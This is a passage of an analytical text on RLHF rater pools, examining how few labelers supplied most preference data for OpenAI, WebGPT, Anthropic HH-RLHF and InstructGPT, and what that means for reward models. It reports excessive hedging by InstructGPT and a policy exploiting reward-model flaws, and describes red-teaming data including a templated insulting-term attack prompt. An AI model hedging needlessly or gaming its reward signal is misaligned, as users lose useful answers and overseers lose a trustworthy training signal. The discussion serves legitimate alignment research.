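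If the raters differed only by random error, a model would learn more from everyone's labels than from one person's, so even a small gain by a personal model over a pooled one counts against pure random error. But personal models may also benefit from differences in what people judged. OpenAI's team drew each batch of summaries from whichever models seemed useful at the time, and its website could send different comparisons to different raters. Someone who mostly compared human-written summaries with machine-written ones would produce different training data from someone who compared two machine-written ones, even if their tastes were identical. The pairs that several raters judged would allow a better test, as the shared items did for Chen and colleagues.

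A rater's consistent pattern of choices may also be a consistent mistake. A rater who never checks summaries against the post will favour fluent but inaccurate ones, and a personal reward model will learn this habit as easily as a preference for short summaries. Researchers can use rater identifiers to separate random error from stable habits, but they need some standard other than the raters' choices to decide whether a habit is a taste or an error.

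### More raters with fewer labels each

Five people who each made thousands of comparisons are an unusually easy case. Bose and colleagues took 40 raters from the same data, trained on 20, and used only 100 or 150 comparisons from each. Their method, LoRe, learns a small set of basic reward functions from all the training raters and models each rater's preferences as a weighted average of those functions. One function might reward coverage and another brevity, though nobody assigns them these meanings. For a new rater, LoRe keeps the functions fixed and learns only the weights, here from 50 comparisons.

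The table compares LoRe with a pooled reward model and with two earlier personalised methods, VPL and PAL, which represent each rater's preferences as a list of numbers. It gives accuracy averaged over 20 random splits, with the 20 training raters and the 20 new ones combined.

| Reward model | 100 comparisons per training rater | 150 comparisons per training rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made, with no training on this data | 56.8% | 56.8% |
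| Pooled | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| VPL | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| PAL | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 66.5% |

LoRe did as well on new raters as on those in the training data. With 150 comparisons per rater, it scored 66.7% on the new raters, against 64.3% for the pooled model. Twenty raters were apparently enough to learn functions that suited twenty others. This is encouraging for small pools, although OpenAI had trained all 40 raters to the same standard.

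With the extra data, the pooled model improved much more than LoRe did, so LoRe's lead fell from 5.6 points to 2.8, and VPL fell slightly behind the pooled model. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning efficiently when labels are scarce, which matters less in a full-sized project. *SCAR* (2025), a paper on a different RLHF problem, included an ordinary pooled reward model with one billion parameters, trained on 92,000 of OpenAI's comparisons. It reached about 74% on validation data. This figure can't be used to rank the methods because the test sets differ, but it shows how well a pooled model can do with enough labels.

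Although two raters agree only 72% of the time, a pooled model may be able to exceed 74%, depending on how the disagreement is spread. If every pair of summaries splits people 83 to 17, a model that always picks the favoured summary is right 83% of the time. If people are unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two raters still agree 72% of the time, but no pooled model can do better than 72%. Stiennon and colleagues found that majority voting raised agreement, which could not happen in the second case. Pooled models therefore probably still have room to improve without any information about who is judging.

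Shashidhar and colleagues give much weaker evidence for personalisation than their report of better win rates suggests. They sorted 21 raters into two groups. The pooled model scored 52.1%, barely better than guessing, and the group models scored 53.2% and 52.7%. They grouped the raters by comparing learned lists of numbers, one list per rater. In their trial with eight numbers per rater, the most similar pair had a similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 lists of eight random numbers, about one pair would be that similar. They describe the work as preliminary.

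Evidence from other data is mixed. Bose and colleagues reported a bigger gain on PRISM, from 62.5% to 71.0%, with an average of fewer than four training examples per person. But in Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM test, giving each person someone else's reward model made little difference to accuracy. Both results could be right if LoRe benefits mainly from having several reward functions to combine, rather than from matching the combination to each person. Swapping the weights between raters would test this on the Reddit data too.

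### What raters disagree about

Rater identifiers can be used to detect that someone has a habit, but not to tell what the habit is. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read the answers on which raters had split and looked for likely reasons. Their two datasets of answers to open-ended requests were MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where no rater had more than a slight preference.

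Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and more than one could apply to a single disagreement. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one case, a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift received one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements in the two datasets, respectively, and unclear requests to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. They concluded that factors such as style and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that treating dissent as noise is therefore a mistake.

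The evidence for that conclusion is less direct than the percentage suggests. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 disagreements from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with kappa values of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They also inferred the causes from the texts and did not track individual raters across comparisons. A rater who chose the short answer to the jewellery question may have preferred a long answer to the next one, so a disagreement over answers in different styles does not prove that raters have stable tastes.

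Taste would probably account for a smaller share of labeler disagreement on OpenAI's summaries than on open-ended requests. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), to limit the effect of length. Their raters also worked to the researchers' standard. Open-ended requests leave far more room for preference, and they are closer to what people ask chat assistants today.

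Zhang and colleagues then checked how reward models handled the split pairs. In one test on HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5 scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, 1.22 when they split, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A policy tuned on such scores would learn to favour one answer almost as firmly as if everyone had agreed.

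This is partly because developers often reduce several labels to the majority choice before training, so a vote of two to one looks the same as a vote of three to nothing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one split is best fit by a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas a unanimous vote is best fit by the largest gap the reward model can produce. OpenAI usually collects only one label per pair, which has a similar effect because every such pair looks unanimous. Only other raters' choices on similar pairs can bring the scores closer together.

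Keeping every rater's label lowered the model's average confidence in its preferred answer from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, but the model still did not distinguish these pairs well from pairs where they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It separated the two kinds of pairs better, raising AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a model can predict that people will disagree about an answer, but not which people will like it.

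More recent work tries to separate quality from taste when collecting judgments. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), five raters scored answers on factual correctness, on relevance, and on being helpful and harmless, and separately on how well each answer met a written list of one user's requirements. Both the preferred and the rejected answers scored well on general quality, so they differed mainly in how well they fit that user. The written list provides the outside standard that OpenAI's comparisons lack, although the raters were applying someone else's preferences rather than expressing their own.

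*TIGER* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, uses a separate reward model for each of five researchers rather than one model of a common standard. All five models start from the same 27-billion-parameter language model, and each then trains only on one researcher's ratings and rankings of ideas.

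## WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant data: a handful of people supplying most labels

The papers on two other early RLHF projects reported how concentrated the labeling was, whereas later researchers had to work this out for OpenAI's summary data by counting rater identifiers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported that five of the project's 56 contractors had provided about half the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a point in an Anthropic project when roughly 20 people had provided about 80% of the data. Besides choosing between answers, WebGPT's contractors wrote example answers, and Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts and steered the conversations.

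### Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that could search the web and quote pages before answering a question. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors supplied 6,209 demonstrations, in which they researched and answered a question. They also supplied 21,548 comparisons, each between two model-written answers with references. The OpenAI team trained the model to imitate the demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

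Ten contractors came from Upwork and provided about 25% of the data. The other 46 came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and provided about 75%. The top five overall provided about 50%. If those five contributed equally, and the other 51 did too, the sum of the squared contribution shares is

5 × 0.10² + 51 × 0.0098² ≈ 0.055

which makes the effective number of raters about 18. Any inequality within either group lowers it.

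The 51 contractors probably did quite unequal amounts of work. Equal shares would have been about 270 tasks each. Nakano and colleagues sent a satisfaction survey to everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, once for demonstrations and twice for comparisons, and got 41 replies in total, or about 14 per round. Some contractors may have ignored the survey or joined after it went out, but so few replies suggest that many did only a little work.

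The top five each worked roughly 500 hours, or about 13 weeks full-time, according to a rough estimate based on the paper's figures. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, so the whole dataset represents about 5,100 hours, and the estimate divides half of that among the five. The other contractors would have averaged 50 hours. This assumes that the five did the same mix of tasks as everyone else, at the same speed. A different mix would change the estimate little, to about 460 hours if they did only comparisons and about 570 if they wrote every demonstration. If practice made them faster than average, they worked fewer hours than estimated.

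Comparisons took so long because the full procedure was elaborate. Contractors rated how far they trusted each reference, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then gave an overall rating. The instructions listed five criteria in rough order of priority, from whether an answer contained unsupported information to how much of the answer was irrelevant. But for most of the project, contractors had to give only the overall rating on nine tasks in ten, and the team trained the reward model on that rating alone, simplified to better, worse or equal.

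Contractors did not have to check facts independently, so their labels depended heavily on which sources they found credible. Nakano and colleagues write that they made difficult decisions about how contractors should rate sources and did not expect everyone to agree. Contractors applied this guidance case by case. If one of the top five had been unusually trusting of, say, health blogs, that leniency could have affected about a tenth of the labels.

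To monitor quality, the researchers completed around 100 comparisons and had every labeler complete the same ones. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If one person called a tie and the other made a definite choice, that counted as half an agreement. These rates are close to the 72% in OpenAI's summary project, and it is just as unclear whether the disagreements came from mistakes or differences in taste. Because everyone judged the same pairs, the researchers could have checked whether the top five labelers had different preferences from the rest, but the paper gives only the overall rates.

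### A fresh panel for one of the two evaluations

Contractors following the training instructions compared WebGPT's answers with those written by the human demonstrators, and preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time. The team also compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The researchers worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want, so for this test they hired new contractors who had not seen those criteria. They gave them short instructions to judge which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who asked. The team also removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any. The new contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

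That result is evidence against the worst possibility, that WebGPT had learned to please only the people who trained it. But the two evaluations used different competing answers as well as different raters, so we cannot tell from the gap between 56% and 69% whether the new contractors' tastes matched those of the original pool. Both groups would have needed to judge the same pairs of answers.

Reddit answers were also fairly easy to beat, because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort replies. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, partly because detailed instructions make it clearer what the raters are judging.

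### About 20 crowdworkers at the start of Anthropic's project

Anthropic's team wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the interface offered two replies, and the worker picked one to continue with. In helpfulness conversations, workers picked the more helpful reply. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower. The team collected the data in three stages:

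| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model's best replies, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already tuned on earlier comparisons | 22,000 | none |

The team recruited US workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who supplied about 80% of the data. The paper does not give the number of other workers. The effective number of raters must have been lower than 1/(20 × 0.04²), or about 31. That would be the figure if the 20 contributed equally, at 4% each, and the remaining 20% came from an unlimited number of workers who each did almost nothing.

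This was the situation when the researchers chose which workers to keep, so it may not describe the finished dataset. They later sent high-priority tasks regularly to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. In a typical week, the MTurk workers produced 80% to 85% of this group's comparisons. If each half had 15 people who split that half's work equally, the effective number of workers would be at most about 22.

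Bai and colleagues also write that MTurk workers produced about 80% of their datasets. This figure covers all MTurk workers and matches the share of the 20 most prolific workers only by coincidence. MTurk workers produced more because they were paid per task, which encouraged them to work quickly and take on more, while Upwork contractors could charge by the hour.

### Chosen for their writing

The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge the replies better. So they chose workers by reading samples of their conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and did not check whether they agreed with the workers' choices. They also banned a few people whose work was very poor. Workers could largely decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, although the researchers told them in the instructions that lying isn't helpful.

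OpenAI's summarization team had dropped applicants who disagreed with the researchers too often. Anthropic had no such filter, so its workers' labels probably reflected more of their own taste. Anthropic's team hoped that a diverse dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checking. But a crowd with an effective size of 31 or fewer offers limited protection against a few people's quirks, and the team had selected its regular workers for a writing style the researchers liked.

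On a sample of about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. If everyone shared one standard and erred only at random, each person would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the OpenAI summaries. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some careless choices.

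Training cannot average out a mistake that most of the pool makes. The team noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken links, although a link is among the easiest claims to check. A reward model trained on these choices would tend to give made-up links higher scores.

The researchers tried to measure the quality of workers' choices by having them review each other's conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to identify. The models also kept changing, so scores from different weeks were hard to compare. The underlying difficulty was that each worker had their own open-ended conversations, so two workers would not normally judge the same pair of replies. The dataset therefore contains little direct evidence of whether the busiest workers chose differently from everyone else.

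The select workers also did not judge independently. The team talked with them daily on Slack and discussed hard cases with the whole group. That probably made their choices more consistent, but it also means 30 people's labels contain less independent information than the formula for the effective number assumes.

Of the 28 select workers who answered an anonymous survey, 20 had at least a college degree and none was 55 or older. Among 115 respondents from the general group, 18 were 55 or older. The pool's nationality may have affected the finished model. When the researchers asked it whether two men should be allowed to marry, it described only US law and US public opinion. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because US-based crowdworkers had trained it in English.

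### Writing the prompts and steering the conversation

Anthropic's crowdworkers influenced the model through the topics they raised as well as the replies they chose. Workers picked the subject of each conversation, which produced about four comparisons and continued each time from the reply they chose. Someone who liked cautious replies would therefore have produced conversations full of them, and the reward model would have learned to judge later turns mostly in conversations where the earlier replies were cautious.

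The reward model could also have learned to identify individual workers from their prompts. A worker with 4% of the finished dataset would have supplied about 6,500 comparisons from 1,600 conversations, enough for recognisable interests and phrases to recur many times. Bai and colleagues did not report testing for this.

The team reused the workers' prompts when it tuned the policy with reinforcement learning, which needs prompts for the model to answer. The conversations supplied 137,000 prompts, and a language model wrote another 369,000 after seeing about ten high-quality human prompts at a time. About 73% of the prompts were therefore imitations of the crowdworkers' own, and they probably covered much the same subjects as the examples. If the busiest workers rarely asked about caring for an elderly parent, for instance, the imitations would probably have rarely covered that subject either.

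The busiest workers may also have been the least like ordinary users. The team discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suggest that workers who had done the task many times may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

In about the last five weeks of data collection, the team tuned a new model roughly once a week on the existing comparisons, had crowdworkers talk to it, and added their choices to the data for the next model. Upwork contractors could also rewrite a reply, and the team recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the data from this stage. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a model trained partly on the new comparisons to one trained only on data from the first stage.

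But a loop of this kind could also reinforce a pool's habits, because each new model offers replies closer to what the same people chose before. Since crowdworkers also judged the result, the test could not show whether the model had become better for everyone or only better suited to them. Crowdworkers also judged the comparison in which Anthropic's model beat professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a high score predicts what users will prefer only if those users "are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

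The KL penalty did little to limit the effect of any such habit. Its weight was 0.001, a hundredth of the value in the earlier example with raters A and B, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. How far the model moved towards the kinds of answer the pool preferred therefore depended mainly on how long the team trained it.

### Attacks per person in the red-teaming data

A companion paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), reports that 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 red-teaming attacks, each a conversation. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, compared with 28 for the others. The effective number of attackers is therefore at most about 77. This pool was broader than the select group, probably because the team also sent red-teaming tasks to its general MTurk workers.

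The team trained the harmlessness reward model only on comparisons from the attacks on one version of the 52-billion-parameter model, which account for 17,739 of the total. The paper does not give each person's share of that subset, so the effective number for the harmlessness comparisons could be higher or lower than 77.

A high count did not always reflect careful work. MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some saved time by using templates. A worker could reuse one template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", many times by changing the group and the letter. Attacks like these add little information about harm, but each resulting comparison counts as much in training as one from a thoughtful conversation.

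People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. The instructions did not define harm, and workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks on the same scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure. Raters might agree more on which of two replies is worse, since that is easier to judge than how bad a whole conversation was. Still, when people disagree this much about a concept, it matters more who supplies most of the labels.

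### One pool's choices in many models

Anthropic released the comparisons in 2022, and they have since become standard in research on reward models. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic used AI feedback to make a model harmless, but still started from assistants it had trained on human comparisons of helpfulness.

The best-known reuse of Anthropic's data outside the company is in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 122,387 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 of its harmlessness comparisons among the data for Meta's reward models. Meta first used public datasets to start training these models while its own raters were still working, then kept the datasets after finding no sign that they did harm. It trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its own safety data, and a smaller portion of helpfulness data. The people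 who red-teamed Anthropic's model in 2021 and 2022 therefore influenced what Meta's chatbot would refuse to do, although Meta's own comparisons diluted their influence.

Researchers also used the data in many smaller experiments. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used about 170,000 of the comparisons in work on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used the harmlessness portion to train a reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models of several sizes on four public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, chosen because earlier work used them so often. The data also served as a test. A February 2024 file listing from Stanford NLP included a test named after the Anthropic dataset, in which Claude evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

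*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, reports that by November 2024 more than 200 models had been trained on it and more than 1,000 papers had cited it. The model count comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It probably includes many small experiments and omits models whose makers did not list their data. The audit found quality problems and no clear concept of harmlessness, which is unsurprising because Anthropic had left workers to interpret the term themselves.

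The dataset was still available in 2026 on AIKosh, the Indian government's AI portal, where the *Anthropic HH-RLHF* page offers it for training and evaluating models. The page gives an update date of 17 August 2026 and lists three downloads. This is evidence that the data is still easy to get, but not that any model released in 2026 was trained on it.

When many developers reuse one dataset, the preferences of its rater pool can look like a consensus. Suppose ten developers train reward models on the same comparisons, and all ten models score a polite refusal above a frank explanation. Their agreement doesn't confirm that people in general prefer the refusal, because all ten models learned from the same workers and would share any error caused by those workers being unrepresentative.

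Later users cannot easily correct for the concentration of labels among a few workers. According to Anthropic's documentation, each record in the preference files contains only a chosen text and a rejected one, with no rater identifier. Developers therefore cannot give less weight to the busiest workers or set aside some people's work for testing. *Secrets of RLHF*, for example, reserved 10% of the comparisons for validation, but without identifiers it could not keep any particular worker's conversations out of the training set.

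### Experiments that left the busiest raters in

Neither Nakano and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues report testing whether the trained model would have been different without its most active raters, though both teams ran closely related experiments.

The WebGPT team trained reward models on different amounts of data and found that each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, but did not report varying who made the comparisons. Removing the top five contractors' labels would remove about half the data, which would probably lower accuracy by a point or two even if their tastes were entirely typical. A fair test of their influence would therefore compare a model trained without their labels with one trained on a random half of the data.

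Anthropic's team split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then tuned a policy on one reward model's scores and checked the policy's progress with the other. The two reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for tuning gave higher scores. The team took this as a sign that the policy was exploiting flaws in that reward model.

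Bai and colleagues do not say that they divided the data by worker. If they split it at random, both reward models could have learned the busiest workers' habits. They acknowledge that the two reward models might share flaws, so the experiment could miss some of them. Dividing the data by worker, as Geva and colleagues did with question authors, would also have tested individual influence.

Ganguli and colleagues accounted for differences between individual workers when they checked their main result, that models tuned with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger. They fitted a statistical model with a separate term for each person's skill, to test whether the result merely reflected who had attacked which model, and the result held. However, one of their two measures of an attack's success was a score from the harmlessness reward model, which was trained on the red-teamers' own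 comparisons. They did not retrain that reward model without the most prolific red-teamers as part of this check.

Outsiders could perhaps run part of the missing test. Anthropic's separate file of red-teaming transcripts includes an anonymous code for each attacker, and many of the harmlessness comparisons should come from the same conversations. Matching the texts might therefore show which attacker made each choice. The helpfulness comparisons, which make up nearly three-quarters of the dataset, have no similar file to match against.

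## InstructGPT: forty contractors and a test on new labelers

In 2022, the InstructGPT team came closer than the WebGPT and Anthropic teams to testing how much a model depends on its particular labelers. Labelers who had produced no training data judged the finished models, and the team also trained reward models on some labelers' preferences and tested them on others'. Both results were reassuring, and the team concluded that its models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers". The strength of this evidence depends on how different the new labelers were from the old ones and on what they were asked to compare.

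### Hiring for agreement with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors wrote example answers, ranked the models' outputs and judged outputs in the main evaluations. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 830 prompts per person. Customers typed most of these prompts into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and the labelers wrote about a fifth of them. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, for a total of between 200,000 and 1.2 million before the team dropped ties.

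Some of the prompts were about sensitive subjects, so the team wanted labelers who would notice harmful content and understand what different groups of people might object to. Applicants took a screening test in four parts:

| What applicants did | How the team judged it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged text that could arouse strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
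| Ranked several answers to a prompt | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts | Researchers' ratings from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Named the topics or cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | Researchers' judgment | None |

The team treated the cutoffs as guides and made the final choice subjectively. The fourth part was a substitute for hiring people by background, which the team could not legally do. It probably brought in some variety, but the other three parts favoured applicants whose judgments matched the researchers'. People from different backgrounds may well disagree about whether a political joke is offensive, and an applicant who often disagreed with the researchers on such cases was less likely to get the job. The cutoff for rankings was also high, given that two researchers comparing the same summaries in OpenAI's earlier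 summary project had agreed only 73% of the time.

The team kept the group small to allow "high-bandwidth communication" with people who did the work full-time. To save money, it usually had only one person label each comparison, so an unusual choice normally went into the training data without a second person's label to compare it with.

Only 19 people answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

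### A second group of labelers

In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this tuning, 85% of the time (±3). When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. But these labelers had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might only have learned their particular preferences.

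The team therefore hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These held-out labelers also preferred every version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, at about the same rate as the training labelers. InstructGPT evidently appealed to people who had not passed the test as well. Setting aside a few of the original 40 would have given weaker evidence of this, because they had been selected for agreeing with the researchers.

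The held-out labelers, who had not been screened, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the training labelers. They may have agreed more because they judged easier pairs. They labeled nothing for training, so their work would have consisted of evaluations, where one answer might come from GPT-3 and be plainly worse. Unless both groups judged the same pairs, the two rates cannot show whether screening made labelers more consistent.

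GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often failed to attempt the task. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote more story-writing assignments instead of a story. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the ball bounces off because pumpkins are strong magnets. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate particular behaviours, so they are not typical, but people with very different tastes would reject both answers. The team acknowledged that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, although the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

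A large difference in quality can hide a difference in taste. Suppose InstructGPT's answers are longer than GPT-3's, and anyone judging on quality alone would choose them 85% of the time, a score gap of 1.73. One group picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and another group 45%. Their tastes raise or lower the gap by 0.2, so the first group prefers InstructGPT 87% of the time and the second 82%. An evaluation with a margin of error of three points on each figure could easily miss this difference. But with the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, a policy tuned to the first group's taste would write long answers 88% of the time, and one tuned to the second group's only 12%.

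Later work on the MultiPref dataset found a similar contrast between overall results and individual choices. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used each group's choices separately to rank the six models that wrote the answers, and got the same order both times. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, which matters only when models are close. Jha estimated that with ten models spread evenly over the same range, switching pools would change the order 86% of the time. A two-point shift would not reverse a lead like InstructGPT's over GPT-3, so such a lead is weak evidence that two pools would agree on closer comparisons.

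The experts and the crowdworkers disagreed more visibly on individual pairs. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Random error could account for most of this apparent difference in taste. If all four people shared one standard and each chose correctly 83% of the time, as in the earlier arithmetic for OpenAI's summaries, the two groups would still pick opposite winners on about 8% of such pairs. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores ties, which MultiPref allows. Jha did not compare two sets of raters from the same pool, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect by chance.

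Three language models that Jha used as judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. This was the one sign of a more systematic difference, and Jha could not explain it.

### Leaving out a fifth of the pool

For its other test, the InstructGPT team split the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. It trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of choices by labelers in their own training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) of choices by labelers in the group left out.

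These figures come from the main text of the preprint. The appendix reverses them, giving 72.4% as the accuracy between groups and 69.6% as the accuracy within groups. The conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* omits the experiment from its main text, so its readers will find only the appendix's figures. The preprint's main text is almost certainly right. It describes the result as a small decrease, and a reward model should not normally predict new labelers' choices better than those of the labelers it was trained on.

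Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models did 22.4 points better than chance on training labelers and 19.6 points better on new ones, which is an eighth less. Their 69.6% accuracy on new labelers is also only three points below the rate at which two training labelers agreed with each other.

This test is better controlled than holding out a single author, as Geva and colleagues did with crowd-written questions. Each group's comparisons were used for both training and testing, so differences in difficulty between groups should largely cancel out. Differences in taste may still not explain all of the 2.8-point drop. Labelers had written a fifth of the prompts, and if they ranked answers to their own prompts, leaving out a group would also have removed its favourite subjects from the training data.

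The team did not publish how evenly the work was spread, but the experiment gives a clue. The team could form five groups of roughly equal size only if nobody had supplied much more than a fifth of the comparisons. The effective number of raters must therefore be between about 5 and 40. This rules out a pool dominated by one person, but the top five contractors could still have supplied half the data, as WebGPT's top five did.

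Within this pool, then, the reward model did not depend heavily on particular people. If the groups were similar in size, most of what it learned from about 32 labelers also held for the other eight. But accuracy is not very sensitive to one person's influence, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, while tuning also depends on the size of the gap. If one busy labeler raised the pool's preference for long answers from 53% to 60%, the reward model would favour long answers either way, and its accuracy on everyone else's choices would not change. Yet with a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy would give long answers 98% of the time instead of 77%. To detect this, the team would have had to tune a policy on each of the five reward models and compare the answers.

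### How far a result on forty people extends

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, distinguish between predicting new choices by the same raters and predicting the choices of people who supplied no data. They proved a limit on how far a reward model's average loss on its training data can lie from its average loss across a whole population. If m raters each label n pairs, then with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

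(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss ranges from 0 to 1. W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's choices, and B is the variance between different raters' average losses. Collecting more labels from each rater shrinks W/n but does not change B, as in the simpler variance formula for a pooled average.

With a B of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the limit for 40 raters stays above 0.08 however many pairs each person labels. For 400 raters, it can fall to about 0.02. These are worst-case figures for a single fixed reward model, and the real difference may be much smaller. For a fixed budget of labels, the limit is lowest when each label comes from a rater newly drawn from the population, though Barreto and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible.

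Like that formula, their proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population of interest. OpenAI hired its labelers through two vendors and kept those who did well on its screening test. The appendix to the InstructGPT paper therefore limits the cross-validation result to new labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". The unscreened group extends the evidence to other workers from the same vendors, but only for the easier comparison with GPT-3.

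### A habit that every labeler may have shared

Cross-validation within a pool, like a split by author, cannot reveal a bias that all the pool's members share. If every labeler picks the more cautious of two answers 70% of the time, a reward model that always favours caution will predict 70% of their choices correctly, both for labelers it trained on and for those held out, so the test would show no gap. If the public picks the cautious answer only half the time, the same reward model would predict the public's choices no better than chance.

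The InstructGPT team described what may be a real case of this. Their model sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, which the researchers thought would most likely make the pumpkin explode, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It then listed factors such as the density of the ball and the distance to the pumpkin before suggesting that the pumpkin might break.

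The InstructGPT researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame for the model's excessive hedging. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may therefore have tended to choose answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to score hedging highly. Tuning would then have made the policy hedge more, even when there was no reason for doubt.

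Neither of the team's tests would have caught this. In one, all five groups of labelers worked for the same researchers. The other compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, and InstructGPT's long-winded answer about pumpkins was still better than GPT-3's answer about magnets.

The explanation remains a suspicion because the team did not collect comparisons with and without the instruction, as Parmar and colleagues did for crowd-written questions. The hedging might also have come from the labelers' example answers or from GPT-3's pretraining text. The team's instructions did not always favour vagueness, either. For the final evaluations, the team told labelers that an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear.

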